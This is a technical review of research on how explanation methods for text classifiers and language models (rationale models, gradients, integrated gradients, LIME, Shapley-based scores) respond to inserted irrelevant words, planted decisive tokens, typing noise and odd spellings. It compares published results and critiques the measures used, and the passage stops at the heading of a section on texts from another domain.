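Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, added irrelevant text to the inputs of rationale models. In these models, one part selects text from the input and another predicts from that selection alone, so the predicting part never receives an inserted sentence that the selecting part leaves out. Because the explanation is built into the model, the results do not directly apply to methods such as LIME, which explain an existing classifier.

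The study compared two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA, with a BERT model that reads the full text. VIB learns its selection by random sampling, while SPECTRA solves an optimisation problem with a fixed budget. A further version of VIB also learned from passages that people had marked as important. The models worked on five datasets:

- FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a passage
- MultiRC, where it judges whether an answer to a question about a text is correct
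- SQuAD, where it finds the answer to a question in a paragraph
- Beer, where it classifies what reviewers thought of a beer's appearance
- Hotel, where it classifies what reviewers thought of a hotel's cleanliness

For the first three, the rationale models selected whole sentences. For the reviews, they selected tokens.

Chen and colleagues inserted three types of text that the models had not been trained on. The first was a random sequence of words, drawn with equal probability from the task's vocabulary. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so such a sequence should contain many more rare words than normal text, which makes it the closest of the three to an outlier token. The second was a random sentence from Wikipedia. The third was an adversarial sentence, written to resemble the input without changing the correct answer. For example, the adversarial sentence for the claim "Jennifer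 Lopez was married" was "Jason Bourne was unmarried", and the one for a positive beer review was "The tea looks horrible".

They used two measures for the explanations. Gold rationale F1 compares the selection with the passage that people marked, or in SQuAD with the sentence that contains the answer. The attack capture rate is the share of the inserted text that the model selects. With $o_k$ for the text inserted into input $k$ and $z_k$ for the selection,

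$$\text{capture rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|o_k \cap z_k|}{|o_k|}$$

The ideal value is 0.

### Effects on performance

Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered the performance of all models by only about 1 to 2 points. Adversarial sentences did far more damage. The following values are accuracy in percent, or F1 for SQuAD, before and after the insertion, averaged over insertions at the start and at the end of the text:

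| Dataset | Full-text model | VIB | SPECTRA | VIB with human markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 | not tested |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 | not tested |

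In their summary, Chen and colleagues report that rationale models in many cases lost less than 10%, while full-text models lost 11% to 27%. Losses on single datasets varied more, from 8 to 34 points for the full-text model. The rationale models lost about 20 points on SQuAD and 35 to 43 on Hotel.

A small loss can also mean that the model's score was already low before the insertion. On MultiRC, SPECTRA lost only half a point, but it ended at 63.3%, almost level with the full-text model at 63.0%. On SQuAD, the full-text model still scored highest after the insertion. Rationale models ended clearly ahead only on Beer and FEVER, and on FEVER only VIB did.

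### How much inserted text the rationales contained

The capture rates need a comparison value, because each rationale model selects a set share of the text. This share was 40% of the sentences on FEVER, 20% on MultiRC, and 15% of the tokens on Hotel. A model that selected at random would capture roughly the same share of the inserted text. The published capture rates are for adversarial sentences, and include these:

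| Dataset and position | Random selection | Model | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, start | about 40% | VIB | 56% |
| FEVER, start | about 40% | VIB with human markings | 88% |
| MultiRC, average of start and end | about 20% | VIB | 36% |
| MultiRC, average of start and end | about 20% | VIB with human markings | 59% |
| Hotel, average of start and end | about 15% | VIB | 18% |
| Hotel, average of start and end | about 15% | SPECTRA | 32% |

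In all of these cases, the models selected the inserted text more often than chance would predict, even where their accuracy held up fairly well. On FEVER, with the adversarial sentence inserted at the start, VIB selected both that sentence and a sentence marked as evidence in 34% of the texts, and was right in 83% of those. It was right in 91% of the texts where it selected only the marked sentence, and in 74% of those where it selected only the adversarial one. The predicting part was often still right when it received a misleading sentence, as long as it also received the real evidence.

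The only known results for random words and Wikipedia sentences are small losses in performance. These do not show that the explanations were stable, because a rationale could be full of random words without harming the prediction.

The position of the adversarial sentence made a large difference. On FEVER and MultiRC, the capture rate fell in all models as it moved from the start of the text towards the end. On SQuAD, VIB's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models had learned where in a text the relevant information usually appears. An insertion test that uses a single position could therefore make the same model look fragile or robust, depending on the position chosen.

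The capture rate can understate how much inserted text affects a model. In the Hotel results, VIB captured only 18% of the inserted text, yet its accuracy fell by 35 points. A model that selects only "filthy" from "My car is very filthy" captures one word out of five, or 20%, but that word expresses the opinion. In a separate check with sentences about a car, VIB selected the adjective in 98.5% of cases when it was "dirty" or "clean", and in 50% when it was "old" or "new". The model for beer reviews selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in only 20.5% of sentences about tea. Studies that insert several words should report the capture rate of the most influential word as well as the average.

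### Human markings and training with irrelevant text

Training on human markings made the explanations more plausible but less stable. On MultiRC, this training raised VIB's gold rationale F1 on clean texts from 15.8 to 36.1, but the F1 fell to 22.7 when Chen and colleagues inserted adversarial sentences. The insertions also reduced task performance by 3 to 9 points more with human markings than without them on all three datasets where they tried both. Explanations that agree well with human readers on normal texts may therefore still be unstable on misleading ones.

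Chen and colleagues got better results when they inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the model for selecting them. On FEVER, this lowered the capture rate for adversarial sentences at the start of the text from 56% to 9% for VIB, and from 88% to 30% for the version with human markings. VIB's loss of accuracy shrank from 5.2 to 0.6 points. The benefit was small on MultiRC, where the loss for the version with human markings fell only from 5.0 to 4.6 points.

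The Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the texts, while the adversarial sentences closely resembled them, so the models had learned something more general than avoiding off-topic text. However, the share of FEVER texts in which VIB selected neither the adversarial sentence nor a marked one rose from 12% to 25%.

An inserted sentence may influence the prediction even when the rationale leaves it out, because the selecting part of the model takes the whole text as input, and an unusual sentence can change which other sentences it selects. A capture rate of 0 shows that the predicting part did not receive the insertion. To rule out an indirect effect, a study would also have to compare the other selected sentences before and after the insertion.

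### Planting a token that decides the label

The opposite test makes the strange token the most important word in the text, so an explanation that ignores it is wrong. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed it for developers checking whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as a name that occurs mostly in negative reviews. They show a film review in which four methods disagree about the token "eastwood" in the same BERT model. The size of the gradient ranks it highest, integrated gradients puts it in the middle, and gradient × input and LIME rank it lowest. A developer who doesn't know what the model uses cannot tell which method is right.

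To create cases with a known answer, Bastings and colleagues added artificial tokens to the vocabulary that did not occur in the original data. They then copied some of the training texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to a rule. There were three rules:

- **Single token.** One token means a negative label and another a positive one.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens decide the label only if a third special token is also present.
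- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The copies made each training set 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, the researchers also inserted one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that the presence of one special token did not mean a text had been altered.

The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on each of three datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. They then tested whether the models relied on the planted tokens, using altered texts whose labels followed the rule. Every model reached at least 99.7% accuracy. Models of the same type trained only on the original data reached 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in these texts revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell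 by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models had also learned the original task.

The main measure is precision, averaged over all texts. When $k$ planted tokens decide a text's label, precision is the share of those tokens that a method ranks in its top $k$.

### Which methods found the planted tokens

The following table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets and, for two planted tokens, across both rules. Integrated gradients uses a mask token as its baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 copies of the input in which some words are replaced by an unknown-word token.

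| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The size of the gradient was almost perfect for BERT but unreliable for the LSTM. It is the length of the gradient vector, without any multiplication by the embedding:

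$$a_i = \left\| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i} \right\|_2$$

Researchers sometimes reject this score because it is never negative and so cannot show which class a token supports. Averaging the numbers in the gradient vector gives a signed score but lets positive and negative values cancel. With averaging, precision for BERT dropped to between 0.34 and 0.46.

Gradient × input had the reverse pattern, with perfect precision for single tokens in the LSTM and poor results for BERT. The normalisation steps in transformers may explain this difference. BERT normalises each token's vector before its first attention layer, and Ali and colleagues proved that such a step removes almost all of the total of the gradient × input scores. The remaining scores may be a poor guide to the tokens' importance. The LSTM has no such step. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would have the same problem,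 because normalisation largely undoes the shrinking of the embeddings along the path. It gave BERT the same precision as gradient × input in all nine tests. Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry vectors unchanged past some of its processing steps, make its gradients less noisy.

Settings could matter as much as the choice of method. With a padding token as the baseline, integrated gradients found as few as 10% of the ordered pairs in short film reviews, about as many as random scores would find. Increasing the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. For LIME, 1,000 copies worked much better than 100 in longer texts, but 3,000 worked only slightly better than 1,000.

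The single-token test is also too easy to show which method to trust. With two planted tokens, a precision of 0.50 can mean that a method always finds one and always misses the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also recorded how far down the ranking someone must read to find both. For long film reviews with the token-in-context rule, the average was 2 tokens when ranking by the size of BERT's gradient but 97 with LIME, although LIME's precision was 0.77. A reader who looks only at LIME's highest-ranked words would often miss one of the two planted tokens.

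All results come from one training run per model, so they don't show how much the precision would vary between runs. The planted tokens were also more common than typical outliers, because altered copies made up one sixth of the training data. A real product code or misspelling might occur only a few times.

The main limitation is that every special token in the test texts helped to decide the label. A method that always ranked strange tokens first would have had perfect precision, even if it also ranked them first for a model that ignored them. This is a realistic concern for the size of the gradient, since in Kamp and colleagues' experiment with classifiers trained on random labels, the plain gradient showed the strongest bias toward certain punctuation marks.

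### Random words in prompts

With a large language model, an insertion test can look at the whole response instead of a single label. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, present a method that removes different sets of words from a prompt and compares each new response with the original one. The similarity $v(S)$ of the response to the remaining words $S$ depends on how many words the two responses share, with less weight on common words. A word's score is the average similarity with the word minus the average without it:

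$$a_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{S \ni i} v(S) - \operatorname*{mean}_{S \not\ni i} v(S)$$

This is simpler than the Shapley formula, which weights the sets according to their size.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models. They then subtracted the average score of the inserted words from the average score of the original words. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings from the model Llama 3, and 0.017 for random scores.

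The researchers conclude that TokenSHAP distinguishes effectively between relevant and irrelevant words, but the comparison with random scores makes this less convincing. Random scores should show no average gap between the two kinds of words, so their gap of 0.017 must have come from chance or the calculation itself. TokenSHAP's gap was only about twice as large.

They also do not report whether the random words left the responses unchanged. Adding "purple" to the prompt "List three fruits" could easily change the answer from apples and bananas to plums and grapes. "Purple" should then have a high score, but this test would count that high score as an error.

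### Measuring the credit for irrelevant wording

Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, first measures the effect on the output, then divides it among the words. The paper is about market researchers who simulate customers with language models, and its revised text covers four open-weight models. In the main example, the model chooses between flight A ($200, 5 hours) and flight B ($350, 2 hours). It has to answer with one letter, and the output to be explained is the log-odds of answering "A".

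Even invisible text can change this output. In the model Muse Glimmer, adding four zero-width spaces raised the probability of flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, and adding a fifth lowered it to 0.500. In Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines after the question lowered the probability from 0.915 to 0.593. An explanation that gave such characters no importance would be wrong, even though it would be plausible.

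To see how much of an answer rests on the products, Mohammadi divided the flight prompt into 49 components, mostly single words, and estimated their Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. An underscore stood in for each missing word. The attribute share $q$ is the part of the total credit, regardless of sign, that goes to the set $\mathcal{A}$ of attribute values, here the two prices and two travel times:

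$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} |a_i|}{\sum_{i \in N} |a_i|}$$

The remaining credit goes to the question, the labels, the connecting words, the line breaks and the answer instruction. Over 16 versions of the flight question with different prices and times, the median attribute shares were:

| Model | Median attribute share |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% |
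| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% |

If all 49 components had equal credit, the share would be 4/49, or 8.2%. In the example above, Muse Glimmer's share was 11.2%, and the component with the most credit was the letter "B" at the end of the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B." Questions about hotels and smartphones gave similar results, and the highest median was 40.1%.

A model can use the products even when their share is low. In ten versions of the question, one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, and all four models chose it every time. The instruction is also necessary, so its credit is not an error. Shapley values mostly compare prompts in which many words are missing, where a lone price means little. In Muse Glimmer's complete prompt, removing any one of the four prices and travel times changed the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, but none of them had a Shapley value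 above 0.37 in size.

Mohammadi used Qwen to test how much the share depends on such choices. The median stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when random tokens or nothing replaced the missing words, or when the output was measured on a different scale. Using random tokens as fillers thus had little effect on the median, although individual scores may have changed more. Grouping the words mattered much more. Counting all words other than the four attribute values as one component raised the median share to 64.7%, partly because positive and negative credit within the group cancelled out.

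### How inserted words change the scores of others

The same study also inserted words and recomputed the scores. Adding "only" before the $200 price raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531. The price's score fell from 0.19 to 0.07, and "only" received 0.07. This is indirect evidence about outliers, because "only" is a common word and was meant to influence the choice, but it shows that inserting a word can lower the score of an unchanged neighbour.

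The sentence "You are a consumer" had a larger effect, although it adds almost no information. When Mohammadi placed it before the question, Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing flight A fell from 0.915 to 0.562. The sentence itself received about 1% of the credit, while the attribute share of the question rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. Its own score makes it look unimportant, even though adding it changed the output and the scores of the other words.

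Another test leaves no words out, so every combination it uses is a complete question. It combines ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, with a $150 change in the price of flight A. The researcher can run all 2,048 combinations and calculate the Shapley values exactly. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the 16 versions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit in three quarters of the versions.

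An insertion test needs more than one prompt because the same word can have different effects when the rest of the prompt is worded differently. Mohammadi added "only" to 1,024 wordings of the flight question. In Muse Glimmer, the word raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

### The same strange token in two models

A method that always ignores strange tokens scores well on tests that insert irrelevant words, and one that always highlights them scores well on tests that insert decisive words. A combined test would give the same text, with the same inserted token, to two models, only one of which relies on that token. A good method should rank the token first for the model that relies on it and near the bottom for the other.

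Bastings and colleagues already trained such a pair of models, but they computed importance scores only for the one that had learned the shortcut. Scoring the other model as well would take little extra work. However, the planted token was absent from that model's training data, so the token's embedding would be untrained and might disturb the output. The model's accuracy of 50% does not rule this out. The labels followed a rule that the model had never learned, so its accuracy would have been 50% even if the token had pushed every prediction towards "positive".

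A better test would make the token equally familiar to both models. Suppose a researcher inserts two strings, "xqzvt" and "plomf", equally often into the training reviews. In model 1's training data, every review with "xqzvt" has a positive label, while "plomf" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. For model 2, the strings swap roles. The test texts are negative reviews that contain both strings, such as "The film was dull xqzvt plomf". Both models should classify these reviews as positive, but because of different strings.

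Let $s_m(o)$ be the share of the total score, regardless of sign, that a method gives to string $o$ in model $m$. The measure

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s_1(\text{xqzvt}) - s_1(\text{plomf})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s_2(\text{plomf}) - s_2(\text{xqzvt})\big]$$

is close to 1 if nearly all the credit goes to the decisive string, and 0 if the method does not distinguish between them. These invented results show how it works:

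| Method | Model 1: "xqzvt", "plomf" | Model 2: "xqzvt", "plomf" | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights every strange string | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0 |
| Ignores every strange string | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0 |
| Favours "xqzvt" because of its form | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Follows what each model uses | 0.85, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.85 | 0.82 |

In model 1 alone, the method that favours "xqzvt" would seem to separate the strings by 0.40. The swap shows that 0.10 of this comes from its preference for that string.

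Before computing any importance scores, the researcher would have to check that one string is decisive for the model and the other is irrelevant. Adding the decisive string should change the label of nearly every negative review. Adding the irrelevant string should leave the predicted probability almost unchanged in many different texts, including some with words removed, since two effects could cancel out in a single review. Repeating the training several times would show whether the results depend on one particular run.

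The design can also test the scores of ordinary words. In model 1, adding only "plomf" to "The film was dull" should leave the score of "dull" almost unchanged, whereas adding only "xqzvt" may change it a lot, because the model now bases its prediction on that string. Varying how often the strings occur in training, from one review in five down to one in several thousand, would show whether a method still identifies a decisive token when it is rare. Below some frequency the model would no longer learn the rule. The check of the decisive string's role would detect this, so that the failure is not blamed on the explanation method.

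## Stability under typing noise, odd spellings and unfamiliar domains

Most unusual tokens in real texts are typing errors, deliberate misspellings and slang, not the random strings and planted tokens that are useful in experiments. Researchers test their effect by introducing them into normal texts in a controlled way and comparing the importance scores before and after. Texts from an unfamiliar domain, such as legal contracts, need a different test because they have no normal version to compare them with.

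### Seven kinds of noise

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, tested gradient-based explanations on five language models with 110 to 350 million parameters: BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews and tweets, and detected hate speech in online posts. The researchers altered between 5% and 95% of the words in each test text, in seven ways. In one film review, the word "artful" changed as follows:

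| Type of noise | What "artful" became |
|---|---|
| Mask | A placeholder for a hidden word |
| Unknown word | A placeholder for a word missing from the vocabulary |
| Inserted character | "artfuVl" |
| Replaced character | "artfjl" |
| Neighbouring key | "artdul" |
| l33t, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits and signs | "@r7fu1" |
| Synonym | "disingenuous" |

Some replacements were only loose synonyms. "Artful" is praise in this review but "disingenuous" is not, so a faithful explanation might have to change when one word replaces the other.

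The study compared gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, and guided backpropagation, which ignores negative values when it traces the gradient back through the network. It measured stability as the Pearson correlation between the word scores of the original text and those of the same text with 5% of its words altered:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(a_i' - \bar{a}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i' - \bar{a}')^2}}$$

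Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{a}'$ are the average scores in the two texts. Unlike rank correlation, Pearson correlation depends mostly on the words with extreme scores. Adding the random string to the invented review gave a rank correlation of 0.8 but a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Pearson correlation can therefore be close to 1 even when the top word loses almost half its score.

### What the noise did to the scores

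Synonyms and neighbouring-key errors generally reduced accuracy and the agreement between explanations and human markings the least. Masks usually reduced them the most, as expected for a token that was absent from these classifiers' fine-tuning. The stability of the scores followed a similar pattern, with gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation more stable under synonyms than under l33t spelling. RoBERTa's explanations were especially sensitive to unknown-word tokens and ELECTRA's to masks.

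Integrated gradients was the most stable method for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. SmoothGrad was more stable than integrated gradients for GPT-2 and OPT, the two largest models, and guided backpropagation was the most stable for OPT. Marjanović and colleagues chart the correlations without printing their values, so readers can rank the methods more reliably than they can estimate the size of the differences.

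High stability did not always mean a good explanation. For GPT-2 and OPT, SmoothGrad's scores remained fairly stable even when half of the words were altered, but they agreed poorly with human markings even on the unaltered text.

The method probably made the explanations look more stable than they were. It left a text unchanged until the chosen percentage amounted to at least one word, so at 5% every text of fewer than 20 words stayed the same. Unless the researchers left these texts out, each adds a correlation of about 1 to the average. If half the texts were unchanged and the rest had a correlation of 0.6, the average would be 0.8. The film reviews are mostly short, and only 62 of them had the human markings the study needed.

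According to the paper, the researchers could replace only about 16% of the words in the film reviews and 18% in the tweets with synonyms. The paper adds that "these" were mainly rare words, slang and misspellings, but that description seems to fit the words without a synonym better. If the printed percentages are right, synonyms may have had small effects partly because they replaced few words.

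The low stability under l33t spelling may also come from how the study scored words. It averaged the scores of each word's fragments, and a tokenizer probably splits "@r7fu1" into more fragments than "artful", which can lower the average.

The most direct evidence on outlier tokens is a further check of whether the altered words themselves received high scores. The correlation between a word's score and whether it had been altered was below 0.3 in absolute value for every combination of model and method. SmoothGrad even tended to give l33t words and unknown-word tokens slightly lower scores. So these methods did not generally highlight a word just because it looked strange. However, opposite effects could also average out to nearly zero, for example if a typing error lowered the score of "wonderful" but raised the score of "the".

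### Can the model's uncertainty serve as a warning?

If a model became uncertain whenever noise spoiled an explanation, a program could use that uncertainty to warn the reader. Marjanović and colleagues tested for this link by correlating the model's uncertainty with how well its explanations matched human annotations. They measured uncertainty from the predicted probabilities and by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

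With the second measure, and with altered texts included, the correlation for film reviews was between −0.07 and −0.38, so explanations were somewhat worse where the model was less certain. The correlation was 0.12 to 0.17 for tweets and 0.10 to 0.45 for hate speech, so uncertain predictions had slightly better explanations. The researchers suggest that training on noisy tweets had taught the models to find the important words even when their predictions were uncertain, but they did not test this by training the same model with and without noisy texts.

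Uncertainty did not reliably indicate wrong predictions. With l33t spelling, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell steeply while its uncertainty hardly rose. Marjanović and colleagues therefore propose treating an unstable explanation as a warning about the model. A developer could add a few typing errors to a text and check whether the importance scores change a lot, without needing the correct label.

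### How often the top word changes

Many users look only at the word with the highest score. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this word changes. They compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoders from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. An encoder reads the whole text in both directions and passes the result to a classifier, whereas a decoder generates text by predicting the next token. The researchers gave the decoders the text in a fixed prompt and read the class probabilities from the tokens that name the labels.

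The study used leave-one-out because it needs only the model's outputs, which is often all a company gets when it rents a model. It took 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), news items (AG News) and long film reviews (IMDB). Each text was altered in six ways: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. Each alteration was applied at three levels of severity, giving 18 altered versions per text and 64,800 comparisons across the six models.

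The flip rate is the share of texts in which the top word is different after the change:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}(x_k) \neq \mathrm{top}(\tilde{x}_k)\big]$$

where $\tilde{x}_k$ is the altered version of text $x_k$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the top words differ and 0 if they do not.

| Model | Parameters | Short reviews | News | Long reviews | Average |
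|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

On average, the top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders. The gap was widest for word deletion (83.4% and 19.8%), followed by word shuffling (69.2% and 22.1%). Synonyms and back-translation had almost no effect on either group, changing the top word in 2.7% to 3.0% of cases for the encoders and 2.1% to 2.2% for the decoders.

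Of the six kinds of change, character changes are the closest to outlier tokens, but the paper reports only that decoders had 72% to 74% fewer flips than encoders. If all six kinds count equally, the averages imply a flip rate for character changes of about 0.62 for encoders and 0.14 for decoders. Applying the reported reduction to the encoder rate gives about 0.17 for decoders.

The encoders were also less stable than the decoders when Zhang and colleagues compared the five highest-scoring words before and after each change. They divided the number of words shared by the two lists by the number of distinct words across both, so lists that share four words score 4/6, or 0.67. The average was 0.60 to 0.62 for the encoders and 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders. In a check with BERT on 180 cases from the short reviews, LIME was even less stable than leave-one-out, with a flip rate of 0.744 compared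 with 0.589.

### When a flip is automatic

A flip need not mean that the model has started to use the text differently. If someone deletes the top word, another word has to take first place. Whether other flips are real depends on how a study decides that two top words are the same. Zhang and colleagues write of the top "word", but their formulas define $\mathrm{top}(x)$ as a *position* in the text. The two rules can disagree, as these changes to the review "The film was wonderful" show:

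| Altered review | Top word | Flip by position? | Flip by spelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful xqzvt | "wonderful" | no | no |
| xqzvt The film was wonderful | "wonderful" | yes | no |
| Film was wonderful | "wonderful" | yes | no |
| The film was wonderfull | "wonderfull" | no | yes |
| The film was great | "great" | no | yes |

With position matching, word deletion produces flips even in a perfectly stable explanation. Suppose a text has $n$ words, the top word is equally likely to be any of them, and someone deletes $d$ words at random. The top word keeps its position only if all the deleted words come after it, so the chance that it is lost or moves is

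$$P = 1 - \frac{n-d}{n(d+1)}$$

With 10% of the words deleted, this figure is 70% for a 20-word text and 96% for a 200-word text. Position matching alone would therefore produce about the same flip rate as the encoders' 0.834.

The decoders' rate of 0.198 would then be possible only if their top word usually stood near the start of the text. The tie-breaking rule could cause this, because the study picks the leftmost word when several share the highest score. A decoder may be so certain about a review that removing any single word leaves the reported probability unchanged. All scores are then zero, and the study picks the first position both before and after the change. It would record a perfectly stable explanation even though the scores contain no information. The paper does not report how often ties occurred.

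Matching by spelling has the opposite weakness, because it would count a respelled word as a different top word. At the lowest severity, character deletion removes 5% of the characters, so the nine-letter word "wonderful" has a $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%, probability of losing at least one letter. At the highest severity, 20%, the probability is 87%. These noise levels are also high, and a text missing a fifth of its characters looks far worse than one with ordinary typing errors.

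Neither rule fits all the published rates. The low rate for synonyms suggests position matching, because spelling matching would make every replacement of the top word a flip. But back-translation usually changes a sentence's length and word order, which should produce many flips under position matching. Its rate of about 0.03 is surprisingly low under either rule, unless most texts came back from German nearly unchanged.

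Future studies could avoid the problem by tracking each word through the change. Let $K$ be the texts whose top word survived intact and $m_k$ the function that gives each surviving word's new position in text $k$. A stricter flip rate is then

$$\mathrm{FR}^{*} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \mathbf{1}\big[\,m_k(\mathrm{top}(x_k)) \neq \mathrm{top}(\tilde{x}_k)\,\big]$$

The share of texts outside $K$ should appear separately, as should the share with tied scores.

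### Are the encoders a fair comparison?

To check whether explanations changed only because the prediction changed, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the flip rate for only the texts that kept their label. It was 0.471 for BERT, 0.465 for RoBERTa and 0.075 to 0.133 for the decoders, so the gap between encoders and decoders remained. This restriction barely affects the encoders, however, because BERT kept its label in 99.2% of cases and RoBERTa in 100.0%.

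The researchers call the combination of stable labels and unstable explanations an "Inconsistency Paradox". But the labels are suspiciously stable, since the changes included deleting a fifth of the words from short film reviews, which should remove the decisive word fairly often. Marjanović and colleagues found that every type of noise in their experiments lowered the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on such reviews. A classifier would produce the same combination if it gave nearly every text the same label, for instance because its final layer had not been trained for the task. The paper does not rule this out, because it gives neither the encoders' accuracy nor any details of their training.

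Even with well-trained encoders, the comparison could not separate the effect of architecture from that of size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. Among the decoders, the flip rate fell from 0.149 for the two smallest models to 0.083 for the largest, which suggests that size matters, but the largest model comes from a different family than the 14-billion-parameter model. GPT-2 and OPT could help separate the two factors because they are decoders only about three times as large as BERT, but Marjanović and colleagues tested them only with gradient-based methods, so their results cannot be used for this comparison.

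The practical advice also needs caution. The researchers, who work for the business software vendor Workday, recommend large decoders where auditors need consistent explanations, although the 70-billion-parameter model costs 636 times as much as BERT. They report that auditors objected to encoder explanations that changed after someone corrected a typing error, but give no data on these cases. They also warn that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. All six models are older than the strongest models of 2026, and the study does not show whether the trend continues in newer models.

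### Why misspellings and missing words act differently

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) explains why a result for word deletion may not carry over to typing errors. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, but changing a letter may make the tokenizer split the word into several unrelated fragments. At the same noise rate, character changes altered the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion did.

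This difference is partly because a text has several times as many characters as words, so a 10% rate means many more character edits. Each character edit also had a larger effect, inserting, removing or replacing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average at that rate, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for each deleted word.

The study measured model outputs, not importance scores. For nine models that turn sentences into vectors, it tested how well the vectors still reflected human judgements of similarity after the text was altered. The models kept 87% to 89% of their original performance when 10% of the words were deleted, but 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. They also differed more from each other under character replacement, with a standard deviation across models of 14.2% of their average, compared with 2.2% under word deletion. For 18 decoders, whose next-token probabilities the researchers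 compared, the equivalent figures were 4.8% under character replacement and 2.0% under word deletion.

Two further results suggest that the tokenizer is a cause. Among sentence models that shared a tokenizer, the variation under character noise fell from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. A model that reads single characters, and so cannot split a misspelled word in a new way, kept 70% of its performance, while three models with ordinary tokenizers kept 49% to 55% after the same training. The number of changed tokens does not fully explain the effect, however, because word edits moved the sentence vector about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens.

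Tao and colleagues did not test explanations, but their results suggest that an explanation method that copes with misspellings in one model may not cope with them in a model that splits the same words differently.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar contrast in the accuracy of large language models. Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.8% of the original problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a noise level of 10%, this fell to 51.8% with neighbouring-key errors and 42.0% with swapped letters. With added filler words, it was 70.9%. A 70-billion-parameter model still lost 13 percentage points to swapped letters, and the most advanced models, including GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode, showed the same pattern. Odd spellings can therefore reduce the accuracy of more capable models too. Filler words are the better control for testing the stability of explanations,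 because if the output stays the same after an insertion, a large change in the importance scores is harder to attribute to the model.

### Texts from another domain

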